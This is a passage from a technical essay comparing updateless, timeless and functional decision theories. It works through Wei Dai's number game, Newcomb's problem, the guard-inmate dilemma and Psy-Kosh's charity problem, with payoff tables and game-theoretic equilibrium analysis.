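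Soares and Fallenstein's own formulation evaluates each policy in turn. It sets the output of the agent's algorithm to that policy in a model of the world, follows the causal and logical effects, and records the expected utility. The agent then applies the policy with the highest expected utility to its observation. This is UDT1.1 in other notation, and it is incomplete in the same way. They say that nobody yet knows how to build such a model in general or how to trace the logical effects through it.

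They also give a version based on proofs, which can be run by hand on the number game. The agent has a list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a list of policies. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a policy for which it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, "if the agent's algorithm returns this policy, this outcome follows". It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns the first policy in alphabetical order.

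In the number game the search begins with $10 and f₁, so it looks for a proof that returning f₁ earns $10. Returning f₁ actually earns $0, but the axioms would still prove the statement if they proved that the agent will not return f₁, because in logic a false supposition implies anything. The agent would then return f₁, contrary to the proof. Soares and Fallenstein use an argument of this kind to show that this can't happen if the axioms are consistent. The search passes over f₁ and f₂, finds a proof for f₃ and stops. The second copy goes through the lists in the same order and stops at the same place, so neither copy needs a separate tie-breaking rule.

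The method defines the best policy but can't be run as a program in general, because it requires telling whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always do. It also has trouble when outcomes depend on chance, because there may be no proof that a policy leads to any particular outcome.

### Maps, single outputs and self-modification

More recent work compares the two versions of UDT by asking whether an agent would want to rewrite itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, state the two rules as follows, where *o* is an observation, *a* an action, π a policy and *u* the agent's utility:

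- UDT1 (they write UDT 1.0): π∗(*o*) = argmaxₐ E(*u* | π∗(*o*) = *a*)
- UDT1.1: π∗ = argmax_π E(*u* | π∗ = π)

"Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. E is an expectation based on the beliefs the agent held before observing anything, supposing that whatever follows the bar is true. It replaces both the intuition function and the utilities.

Demski and colleagues illustrate how UDT1 can fail with a version of the coin game that needs only one agent. You ask the agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If a UDT1 agent assigns probability 0.2 to pressing green on the other turn, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it presses red. A footnote adds that UDT1 would press green every time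 if the two turns looked identical to the agent. The failure therefore depends on the two inputs being different.

An agent like this would have a reason to change its own code if it could. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent has no such reason. For UDT1.1 they assume only that a policy's outward behaviour determines how well it does, which they call Policy Fairness. For any policy that involves rewriting the agent, another policy has the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. For example, a robot could pretend to alter its circuits with a soldering iron and then act as the altered robot would have acted. Under Policy Fairness the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

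In their first theorem about UDT1, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, the agent must also judge each of that policy's actions, considered separately, to be at least as good as its own. The agent that presses red breaks this condition. It would do better to press green on both turns, but on each turn it judges green to be worth $2 less than red. The assumption therefore rules out the failures that led Dai to UDT1.1, and Demski and colleagues admit that the proof relies on it too heavily.

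Another theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions. One of them, Action Coordination, requires the agent to be certain that its best action for one observation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair of actions for two observations. Another requires the agent to estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present all these results as sketches.

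Choosing whole maps gives an agent a reason not to modify itself under much weaker assumptions. Demski and colleagues nevertheless prefer to work with UDT1. In UDT1.1 a single calculation settles every action, so the agent never has to rely on its first-turn judgement when it takes its second turn. Even if it repeats the calculation each time, it does no significant reasoning about other versions of itself. They think this is unrealistic, because no powerful agent could settle its response to every observation in one calculation. The search would take too much computation, and a real agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a situation. They want a theory that explains how an agent could trust thinking it has not yet done.

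### Does UDT1.1 assume coordination?

Their complaint resembles an older one about UDT1.1. Dai asked how two copies that hold different numbers could coordinate. In UDT1.1, the copies seem to decide together before either looks at its number, which arguably assumes the coordination that the theory was supposed to produce.

The forum post *Functional Side Effects* states the objection more exactly. In UDT1.1, the copy with the number 1 acts as though it fully controlled the output of the copy with the number 2. The post grants that this is fair in Dai's game but doubts that it is fair in general, since the copies in another problem might have different utility functions. It prefers that the copy with the number 1 look for a way to choose between A and B that has the side effect of the other copy making the opposite choice. The copy with the number 1 might then decide to run UDT1.1, but it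 would have reached UDT1.1 by reasoning about the game instead of starting from UDT1.1.

McAllister answered, in a discussion on the forum, that the agent doesn't assume control over anyone. It considers what would happen throughout the world if it implemented a given map, including what the other copy would output. Whether to call that output controlled or a side effect seemed to him a matter of wording. He also denied that the agent is binding itself to a plan. He imagined an agent that stores its input in external memory, chooses a map, and only then reads the input. The agent follows the map because its program works that way, so it doesn't need an earlier promise.

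A copy that has already seen its number can do the same. It doesn't need to forget the 1, because it can calculate the values of the four maps without using it. This gets harder if the copy has already used the 1 for something else, since the 1 may have changed how it calculates. Another participant suggested, and McAllister agreed, that "input" should mean whatever information the agent has not yet processed, and that everything else should count as part of its decision procedure. Under this definition, two copies that have already processed different information may be running different procedures, and UDT1.1 doesn't guarantee that they will choose the same map.

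The better reply to the charge of stipulation is that UDT1.1 has one rule, to carry out the map with the highest expected utility, and no separate instruction to coordinate. The rule leads to different behaviour in different games. If Omega paid the copies for matching, f₁ and f₂ would be worth $10 each and f₃ and f₄ nothing, so the agent would choose f₁ and both copies would pick A. The twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma share a single input, so the only maps to compare are "cooperate" and "defect", and UDT1.1 leads to the same choice as UDT1. UDT1.1 also pays in counterfactual mugging.

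The tie-breaking rule also applies beyond the number game. Any theory in which an agent maximises something needs a way to choose between equal options, and "take the first on the list" works for all such theories. The order of the list can be arbitrary as long as the copies use the same one, which they do because they run the same code.

This answers the charge that Dai wrote the solution into the procedure, but it doesn't restore his original hope for logical dependence. He concluded from the number game that copies could not always coordinate by considering logical dependence alone, even when they share all their preferences. He offered UDT1.1 as a fix only for agents that already have the same source code and the same preferences.

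## How timeless and functional decision theory handle the case

Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* because he doubted that Yudkowsky would soon publish his own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT). TDT appeared first as a summary on the forum and then in a long paper in 2010. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published its successor, functional decision theory (FDT). In both theories, as in UDT1, a choice settles the result of a computation wherever that computation runs. How they handle the number game depends on which computation that is, particularly whether it includes the number a copy holds.

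### Timeless decision theory

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarizes TDT in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of the abstract computation it implements, in every instance and simulation of that computation. In a slightly longer version, the agent draws a causal graph with extra nodes for the results of computations that it can describe but has not worked out. It takes as given what it knows about the starting conditions of its own decision, then sets the node for its own output to each option in turn and compares what would follow. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper has the same structure. It presents TDT as an extension of decision theory over causal networks and treats the agent's decision as the output of an abstract process.

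The forum post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the rule as a formula. The agent picks the action A with the highest value of

Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and □→ means "if the first were so, the second would be so".

In the number game, "this computation" could mean the procedure run on the number 1 (the narrow reading) or the procedure in general, which both copies run (the wide reading). Yudkowsky's steps support the narrow reading, because once a copy has read its number, that number is one of the known starting conditions of its decision.

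On the narrow reading, copy 1 sets the result for input 1, and copy 2's pick comes from a different computation. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes TDT's rule that a choice determines the agent's own computation and any others that depend on it. But the rule doesn't specify whether the result for input 2 depends on the result for input 1, or the reverse. If copy 1 assumes that the two results match, or that they are opposite, it ends up with one of Dai's ties. If it assumes no dependence, it has to guess what copy 2 will pick.

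The wide reading does no better as long as the options are single actions. Setting the shared computation to A or B makes both copies pick that action, so each option is worth nothing. To win, a copy would have to set the output to a rule such as "A on 1, B on 2". The formula compares only single actions, which excludes such a rule, though nothing else in the theory forbids it. One reader of Yudkowsky's summary compared it with his own formulation, in which the agent computes the expected utility of a whole strategy, a mapping from inputs to outputs.

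The later forum post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* reports that Dai suggested TDT might share UDT1's bug. TDT's formula confirms this, but its verbal rule is ambiguous because "the abstract computation you implement" doesn't specify whether the input is part of that computation. Yudkowsky and Soares removed this ambiguity in their equation for FDT.

### Equation (4)

Yudkowsky and Soares number it (4) in their paper:

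FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what it has observed, V for the utility of the outcome, and *a* for an action. G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical as well as causal dependence. The expression FDT(P, G, x) has a different meaning on each side. On the left it is the act that the theory recommends. On the right it is a variable in the agent's own model, which stands for that recommendation before the agent has worked it out. (The paper underlines the letters on the right to keep the two apart.)

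The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest as it was. It also cuts any arrows that lead into the variable, so setting it gives the agent no evidence about the variable's causes.

Newcomb's problem shows how the equation works. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and is empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist sets the variable for her physical act. That act does not affect the prediction, so the opaque box has the same chance of being full either way, and taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher. An FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision function. Her act and the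 prediction both depend on that output, so she takes only the opaque box, which has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

When the observation changes from x to y, a causal decision theorist conditions her probabilities on y instead of x, whereas an FDT agent keeps the same probabilities and sets the variable FDT(P, G, y) instead of FDT(P, G, x). Setting this variable expresses, as an operation on a graph, the question Dai asked in UDT1: what would follow if S returned Y *on input X*?

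A second version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, shows why Yudkowsky and Soares want this. The predictor fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees two full boxes and updates on what she sees will take both. The FDT agent chooses her output for the observation "both full", and the predictor's decision to fill the box depends on that output. If the predictor is again 99 per cent accurate, and the agent would take both boxes if the second were empty, then leaving the $1,000 yields $990,010 on average and taking it yields $11,000.

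This calculation already involves two inputs, "both full" and "second box empty". The agent chooses her output for the first and needs a belief about her output for the second. That belief does not affect her choice here, because leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is much better whatever she would do on seeing an empty box.

### The number game under equation (4)

In the number game, the agent's model has one node for its output on input 1 and another for its output on input 2. Each node determines one copy's pick, and the two picks together determine the payment. When copy 1 sets its node to A, the node for input 2 keeps its prior probabilities. Copy 1 therefore uses the same threshold as causal decision theory, as does UDT1 when it treats the outputs as independent. Copy 1 picks A if the prior probability *q* of A on input 2 is below one half, and B if *q* is above one half. FDT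 differs from causal decision theory only when the agent's output affects something besides its own act, and in this game copy 1's output on input 1 does not.

The prior is now a belief about the agent's own theory. Since neither copy updates on its number, both use the same P, which includes the probability *p* that FDT outputs A on input 1 and the probability *q* for input 2. In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent form such beliefs by reflection. An agent who can follow the argument for taking one box becomes nearly certain that she will take one. The same method can be tried on the number game.

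Suppose that *p* and *q* both start at 0.6. Then A is worth $4 to each copy and B is worth $6, so each would output B. An agent that notices this lowers both probabilities to 0. Now A is worth $10 to each copy, so each would output A, and the agent has to raise both probabilities to 1. Then B is better again, and the revisions never end.

Let *p* start at 0.6 and *q* at 0.4. Copy 1 finds that A is worth $6 and outputs A. Copy 2 finds that A is worth $4 and outputs B. The agent revises *p* to 1 and *q* to 0, which leads to the same two outputs, so the beliefs stay there and the copies earn $10 each. This kind of reflection turns a small initial difference between the two inputs into certainty, but it doesn't create a difference if there was none.

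This weakens a contrast that Yudkowsky and Soares draw with evidential decision theory. An evidential agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes cannot condition on taking one, so she takes both. They object that her choice depends on her prior beliefs about her own act in a way that an FDT agent's does not. They are right about Newcomb's problem, but in the number game the FDT agent's prior about what she would do with the other number determines what she does with this one.

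The result would change if G had an arrow from the output on 1 to the output on 2 and the agent believed the two outputs were the same. Copy 1 would then expect $0 from either option and would output A because it is first on its list. Copy 2 would set its own node, which cuts the arrow, so it would treat copy 1's output as fixed. If it could work out how copy 1 had broken the tie, it would output B, and the copies would be paid. But an arrow in the other direction would be equally justified, and drawing the arrow from 1 to 2 already assumes that copy 1 leads and copy 2 follows. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding such arrows, and they call the lack of one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

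It is unclear what it means to suppose that a fixed function had a different output. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a note on FDT, lists several ways to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might be a different operation, or it might behave normally except on that one pair of numbers, in which case 1 + 6288 + 1047 would still be 7336. The note raises the same question about FDT, since supposing that it recommended something else could mean changing the whole procedure or only its output in one case.

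Under equation (4) without an arrow between the nodes, copy 1 considers a function that differs from its own only on input 1, so copy 2's output stays fixed. Changing the whole procedure would let copy 2's output vary too, but we would then have to specify how.

### The version that chooses policies

Yudkowsky and Soares knew that equation (4) was not the whole story. A footnote to their paper says that in their preferred formalization, agents "iterate over *policies* (mappings from observations to actions)" instead of actions. The footnote adds that the difference matters in certain multi-agent dilemmas but in none of those that the paper discusses. They don't write out the preferred version. A natural way to do it, following the form of equation (4), is

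π∗ = argmax_π E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π)),

after which the agent performs π∗(x). The observation has dropped out of the node's name, so both copies set the same node, and both picks are downstream of it. This is UDT1.1 with Pearl's operator in place of Dai's intuition function, and it wins the number game in the same way.

In a discussion of Dai's game, one forum participant was mystified that the published theory had dropped the choice of whole maps and gone back to UDT1. Another reader complained similarly about a second published paper on the theory, which in his view alludes to UDT1.1 but describes something closer to the original. The complaint is fair about equation (4), which is the version most people learn from the paper. Soares had also already recommended policy selection in his 2014 paper with Fallenstein. But the footnote shows that the authors had not given up the idea.

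Some of the paper's informal passages also fit the policy version better than the equation. An FDT agent who faces her psychological twin reasons that they are both following the same reasoning, and asks what they should conclude from it. The twins observe nothing that distinguishes them, so it makes no difference whether they conclude with an act or a rule. If the copies in the number game asked the same question, they would be paid only if they concluded with a rule that covers both numbers.

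### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* tests equation (4) on a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone clones a deterministic agent and makes the two clones play each other. A random draw makes one of them the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns its own role, and they cannot communicate. In each cell the inmate's payoff comes first:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
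|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets one more than an inmate would get in the same position. Each player still does better by defecting whatever the other does, as in the usual dilemma.

The graph in the post has one node for FDT's output on learning "guard" and another for its output on learning "inmate", and neither leads to the other. Suppose the guard thinks the inmate will cooperate with probability *r*. Cooperating is worth 4*r* − 4(1 − *r*) = 8*r* − 4 to the guard, and defecting is worth 6*r*, so defecting is better by 4 − 2*r*. The inmate's payoffs give the same difference. Since this difference is always at least 2, both defect. The inmate gets −1 and the guard 0, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them 3 and 4. The right prior beliefs could help the copies in the number game, but no value of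 *r* helps here.

The post uses this result to apply a test from the FDT paper to FDT itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and they fault causal decision theory for advising an agent to stop using it before future dilemmas of this kind. An agent that expected to play the guard-inmate game would want to follow the rule "cooperate in either role". If FDT means equation (4), the agent would therefore want to stop using FDT.

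The author considers the reply that the graph leaves out a link between the two outputs. A function can recommend one act to guards and another to inmates, so neither output can be downstream of the other. Both might be downstream of an earlier computation C, but an agent that follows equation (4) sets its own output directly. This cuts the arrow from C to that output, so the agent learns nothing about C or the other clone.

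The result would be different if the agent conditioned on its output instead of setting it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT like this, but say nobody has yet defined the conditional probabilities it needs. If the guard thinks the clones' acts will match with probability *m* whichever act it chooses, cooperating is worth 8*m* − 4 and defecting is worth 6(1 − *m*). The guard cooperates if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and so does the inmate. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the number game, where believing that the acts match makes A and B equally bad.

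A commenter then pointed out the footnote about policies, and the author accepted it as a solution. The repair is to add a policy node upstream of every individual output. Its values are all the combinations of outputs, and the agent works out the updateless expected value of each. Judged from before the draw, either role is equally likely, so each combination is worth the average of the two payoffs:

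| Policy | Inmate gets | Guard gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate in both roles** | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| **Cooperate as inmate, defect as guard** | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| **Defect as inmate, cooperate as guard** | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| **Defect in both roles** | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The best policy is to cooperate in both roles, so both clones cooperate. The author added a note to the post saying that the criticism applies to the paper's formulation and not necessarily to the one its authors prefer.

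Cooperation here depends more on the averages than on the policy node, though. The author had noticed that the paper is unclear about whether an FDT agent updates on its observation when it values outcomes, and assumed that it doesn't. On that assumption, an agent that follows equation (4) cooperates too. If the inmate cooperates, the average is 3.5 if the guard cooperates and 0.5 if the guard defects. If the inmate defects, the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Cooperating is better for the guard in both cases, and the same holds for the inmate, so both cooperate without any link between their outputs.

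Defection returns only if each clone values only the payoff for its own role, and then the policy node doesn't help either. The guard prefers the policy where guards defect and inmates cooperate, which gives it 6, and the inmate prefers the policy where inmates defect and guards cooperate, which gives it 5. Each follows its part of the policy it prefers, so both defect. The guard-inmate game therefore shows why an agent should value outcomes as it did before it learned its role, but it is little evidence about whether the agent needs to choose a whole map. The number game is a better test of equation (4), because both copies receive the same amount and averaging over the numbers changes nothing.

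### Twins in red and blue rooms

In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a case against FDT. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply by an academic decision theorist with some sympathy for FDT, describes the case as a contrast between rationalist enthusiasm and academic scepticism. Part of the case is that FDT has no answer when two procedures are similar but not identical. My decision function could not logically have returned a different output, and there seems to be no fact about what a slightly different function would have returned if it had. One example is a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one but reverses the sign of every answer. It is hard to say whether the two calculators run the same algorithm.

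One commenter answered that an agent can prove a link between two procedures. In his example, he sits in a red room and plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against his twin, who sits in a blue one. They run on programming languages that differ only in that capital and small letters are swapped. If FDT cooperates in his situation, there is a complete record of the computation that led it to cooperate. Swapping the words "red" and "blue" throughout the record gives another legal computation, so FDT also cooperates for an agent in a blue room whose twin is in a red one. The twin is in exactly that position, and translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so the twin cooperates as well. By the same argument, if FDT defects in his situation, they both defect. He prefers mutual cooperation, so he cooperates.

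The argument goes further than a version of FDT that recognises only exact copies. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* treats the question of when two agents are similar enough as unsolved, and calls such a version "Self-FDT" because it cooperates reliably only with agents that share its source code. In equation (4), the commenter has a reason to merge two nodes into one. Setting the merged node fixes what both twins do, although their observations differ.

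The swap works only if the procedure uses the colours as mere labels. If the agent broke ties by the alphabetical order of the room colours, swapping the words would turn a legal record into an illegal one. The guard and the inmate differ in their payoffs as well as their names, so swapping the words "guard" and "inmate" is not enough. But every comparison the guard makes is the same as the inmate's with one added to both sides. If the procedure uses only the differences between payoffs, the argument still works, and even clones that count only their own payoffs would cooperate.

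In Dai's number game, the agent can swap the numbers 1 and 2 in the record of its computation. If its procedure treats them only as labels, the result is a legal computation in which the other copy, holding the 2, reaches the same output. So the copies provably match, and both get nothing. The same argument gave the twins in coloured rooms a reason to cooperate, but here it proves that no deterministic procedure that treats the numbers as interchangeable labels can win, however much it knows about its copy.

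The letters A and B can be exchanged too, so there are three cases:

| What we exchange in the record | What follows if the record stays legal | Payment to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | The copies give the same output | $0 |
| **A and B** | The same copy, in the same situation, gives both outputs, which is impossible | None |
| **1 and 2, and A and B** | The copies give opposite outputs | $10 |

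The second row means that a deterministic procedure always has to favour one letter somewhere, for example by taking the first option on its list. The third row describes a player who pairs the first number with the first letter and the second number with the second letter. Her reasoning stays the same when the numbers and the letters are both exchanged, so her copy picks the other letter. But an agent can't just assume that it reasons this way, because the assumption is false if its tie-breaking rule ignores the number, as in Dai's second case. The tie-breaking rule must also stay the same under both exchanges, as "A if I hold 1, B if I hold 2" does.

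UDT1.1 avoids the first row because of the order of its list of maps. Exchanging 1 and 2 turns "A on 1, B on 2" into "B on 1, A on 2", which comes later on the list, so in the altered record the agent no longer takes the first of the best maps. The policy version of FDT avoids the first row in the same way. Both procedures treat the two numbers differently only when choosing between two equally good maps.

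### FDT as a search over programs

A 2026 reformulation of FDT does without the graph and the "do" operator. It describes both the agent and the world as programs. The agent's program, its policy, takes observations and returns actions. The world's program, the environment, takes a policy and returns a utility. A decision procedure then only has to run the environment with every possible policy and keep the one with the highest result:

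Policy∗ = argmax Env(Policy)

The environment represents a dependence between two things by calling the same program twice. In the twins' dilemma, it calls the policy once for the agent's move and once for the twin's, so the moves can't differ. With the payoffs in this account, a policy that cooperates returns 10 and one that defects returns −5. In Newcomb's problem, the environment calls the policy once to make the prediction and once to make the choice.

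On this account, the causal decision theorist imagines a different environment, in which something outside the agent replaces its choice with another after the policy has returned it. A cosmic ray might do this by flipping a bit in the agent's hardware after the predictor had finished. She would be right to take both boxes in a world where that could happen, so the dispute between the theories becomes a dispute about what kind of world the agent is in.

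The environment for the number game calls the policy on 1 and on 2, then returns $10 if the results differ and $0 if they match. The search keeps one of the two maps that earn $10. As under UDT1.1, both copies keep the same map if they break the tie in the same way.

So this reading gives the right answer at once, but it is a reading of the footnote and not of equation (4). To express equation (4) in the same terms, we would have to replace the result of every call on input 1 and let the call on input 2 run the agent's existing policy. The difference between the theories is then a difference in how much of the program the agent imagines changing:

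| Theory | What the agent replaces | Twins' dilemma | Number game, for the copy with number 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal decision theory** | Its own act, after the policy has run | Defects | Picks A if *q* is below ½, B if above |
| **FDT, equation (4)** | Every result of the policy on the input received | Cooperates | Picks A if *q* is below ½, B if above |
| **FDT over policies** | The whole policy | Cooperates | Picks A, as part of "A on 1, B on 2" |

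In the number game, the environment calls the policy on input 1 only once, for copy 1's own pick, so the first two theories make the same replacement and give the same advice. In the twins' dilemma, the environment makes the same call twice, and their replacements and advice differ.

In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar search, in which an agent asks what would happen if it made its decisions with each of a set of other functions, then imitates the best one. They introduce it as a possible way to avoid reasoning about impossible suppositions, but conclude that it doesn't avoid them. A predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's actual function, the one that does the searching. If the agent supposes only that it behaves like some other function, the prediction stays the same, and the supposition leaves out the connection between decision and prediction that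 FDT relies on. The agent has to suppose that every predictor of its actual function also predicts as if that function behaved like the other one, which is the kind of supposition the search was meant to avoid.

Writing the world as a program doesn't remove this difficulty, because whoever writes the program still has to decide where the policy appears in it. If the predictor runs the agent's own code, the prediction is a call to the policy. If she uses notes, a rough model or a program of her own design, the writer has to judge whether to put a call there, which is the same judgement that FDT needs for its graph. The number game doesn't require this judgement, because Dai's rules specify that both copies run the same procedure.

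## The copies as players with one payoff

Game theory can describe the number game without mentioning decision procedures. The copies at inputs 1 and 2 are the two players, and every outcome is worth the same to both, which makes it a common-payoff game. Two strangers who each wanted the $10 would fit the same description, so any advice that follows from it can't depend on the players being copies.

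### The equilibria of the number game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. A choice can be random, such as "pick A with probability 0.3". "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are both equilibria, because a copy that switched on its own would match the other and lose $10. If both copies pick A, or both pick B, either one would gain $10 by switching alone, so neither outcome is an equilibrium.

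In one more equilibrium, both copies choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that copy 1 picks A and *q* the probability that copy 2 does. Copy 1 is willing to randomize only if A and B give it the same expected payoff, which happens only when *q* is one half. Likewise, copy 2 is willing to randomize only when *p* is one half. So it is an equilibrium for each copy to pick A with probability one half, independently of the other, and each copy's expected payoff is then $5. There are no other equilibria, because if *q* is not one half, copy 1 always picks one letter, and copy 2's best reply is always to pick the other.

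| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Expected payment to each | Cost to a copy of changing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | $10 | $10 |
| B | A | $10 | $10 |
| Fair coin | Its own fair coin | $5 | Nothing |

Each copy flipping a fair coin is the only equilibrium in which both copies play the same way, which is why $5 was the most they could expect when they ignored their numbers. This equilibrium is also unstable, because if copy 2's coin favours A slightly, say with probability 0.6, copy 1 does best to pick B every time.

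In a common-payoff game, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing only its own part, the changed plan would be worth more to everybody, and the original would not have been the best. But an equilibrium can fall short of the best plan, as it does for the copies with the coins, who could each get $10 instead of $5 only by changing together.

### Following the best plan alone

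In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev (2018) argued that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, then "everyone uses UDT" is an equilibrium, and it gives each of them the highest expected utility the game allows. He concluded that a player can adopt UDT on her own, without having to assume that the others use it.

In the discussion below the post, he restated the idea as a rule for games where everyone has the same utility function. Players should follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and keep to it however their beliefs change during the game.

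This rule differs from the theories covered so far because it doesn't refer to itself. A UDT agent reasons about what its own algorithm does, and to use that method with another person, you would have to prove detailed theorems about how her mind works. Slepnev had told people for years that this made UDT unusable in real life, but he thought the new rule could be used there. The other players don't have to resemble you, as long as they are rational enough and have no incentive to cheat you. Nobody has such an incentive in a common-payoff game.

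Slepnev listed three problems that the rule covers, including the number game and the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a man who passes identical motorway exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. The driver's decisions at the different exits are like the choices of several players who want the same thing. An agent with perfect memory and no other players needs only ordinary expected utility theory, which Slepnev regards as a special case of UDT.

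The remaining problem comes from a forum user called Psy-Kosh, and it shows why the rule tells players to ignore changes in their beliefs. An organiser tosses a fair coin in front of nobody. After tails, nine out of ten people become "deciders", and after heads only one does, in both cases at random. Each decider learns only that she is one and must say "yea" or "nay" without consulting anyone. The answers determine a donation to charity, which is all that any of them cares about:

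| | All deciders say yea | All deciders say nay | Deciders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tails (nine deciders)** | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |
| **Heads (one decider)** | $100 | $700 | Impossible |

Before the toss, the plan "say yea" is worth $550 on average and the plan "say nay" is worth $700. But a person is nine times as likely to become a decider after tails as after heads, so someone who learns she is a decider should assign tails a probability of 0.9. With these probabilities, yea is worth $910 on average and nay is still worth $700. If all ten people reason this way, the deciders say yea and the charity gets $550 on average. Under Slepnev's rule, they keep to the plan that was best before the toss, and the charity gets $700.

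A commenter asked whether it would be more accurate to say that a player is *justified in assuming* that the others use UDT than to say that she needn't assume it. If the others in Psy-Kosh's problem have all decided on yea, she shouldn't say nay by herself. The figures support the commenter. For any one person, there is a 45 per cent chance that the coin lands tails and she is a decider, and a 5 per cent chance that it lands heads and she is a decider. If everyone else says yea, her own yea adds 0.45 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $100 = $455 to the expected donation. Her nay would add only 0.05 × $700 = $35, because after tails it would cause a disagreement.

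So "everyone says yea" is also an equilibrium, though one with a lower payoff. A player has a reason to follow an equilibrium plan *if* the others do, and this is as true of yea as of nay. To prefer nay, she needs to expect that the others will also look for the best plan. Slepnev agreed that "justified in assuming" sounded right, but added that he was very unsure about the whole idea, which kept "flip-flopping" for him.

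Someone else doubted that UDT had ever made the assumption. As he remembered the theory, the possible worlds include everything that feeds into the decision algorithm, and other players are part of those worlds. Slepnev answered that the point was subtle and he wasn't certain it made sense. His rule does change what a player has to know, though. A UDT agent must know how her algorithm is linked to the other players' behaviour, while a player following the new rule must know that the others share her utility function and are looking for the same plan.

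Unlike Psy-Kosh's problem, the number game has two plans tied for best. Slepnev's rule is to choose the simplest, but neither "A on 1, B on 2" nor "B on 1, A on 2" is obviously simpler. Two copies with the same code will agree because they judge simplicity the same way. Two strangers will probably agree too, but only because people tend to pair the first letter with the first number.

Slepnev thought the rule could be extended to some games in which the players value outcomes differently, provided a group of them can jointly secure the best result for every member. Even then, the rule does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. He saw this exclusion as a good sign, because players who cooperate in that game have to guard against cheating, and none of the problems his rule solves involves a temptation to cheat.

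### Local and global optimality

Abram Demski doubted that the post went as far as UDT1.1. Players can each choose rationally given what the others do and still be stuck in a poor equilibrium, so he thought the idea was more like the original UDT1.

He based this on a result from Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). Taylor considers an agent that acts several times and at each step knows only its current observation. The number game fits this description if we treat the two copies as two steps of one agent, which observes 1 at one step and 2 at the other. A policy is globally optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. It is locally optimal if, at every observation, each action the agent might take is at least as good as any other, assuming the rest of the policy stays the same.

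The same observation can arise in several states of the world, so the agent needs probabilities for which state it is in. Taylor uses the self-indication assumption (the SIA of the title), which weights each state by the expected number of times the agent is in it. A locally optimal policy is then one that a causal decision theorist with those probabilities would have no reason to change.

Every globally optimal policy is locally optimal. Taylor proves this by shifting a little probability from one action to another at a single observation. The change in the agent's total expected utility is proportional to the difference between the values of the two actions, weighted by how often the agent expects to be in each state. If the agent could do better at any observation, a small shift would therefore improve the whole policy, so the original policy could not have been globally optimal. Taylor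 points out that the converse fails for the same reason that some equilibria in cooperative games are not the best ones. In the number game, the locally optimal policies are the three equilibria, including the one that pays $5.

Demski concluded that UDT1.1 selects among equilibria. Dai's earlier post on the number game was titled "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy", and the globally optimal strategies are a subset of the locally optimal ones. A later post, *CDT=EDT=UDT*, attributes the difference to a power of "self-coordination" that UDT has and causal reasoning with SIA lacks.

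The comments on Taylor's post suggest where that power comes from. One commenter objected that an evidential rule cannot let agents with different observations coordinate if it also keeps the rest of the policy fixed. The commenter who had proposed the rule agreed, but saw no good evidential way around the problem. He thought an agent had to judge policies from before the observation to have consistent preferences among them, because it may favour different policies after different observations.

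### What UDT1.1 repairs

Slepnev rejected Demski's description. In his view, UDT1.1 corrects a mistake in how UDT1 handles observations and lets agents reach equilibria they couldn't reach before. He didn't think it had anything to do with choosing among equilibria.

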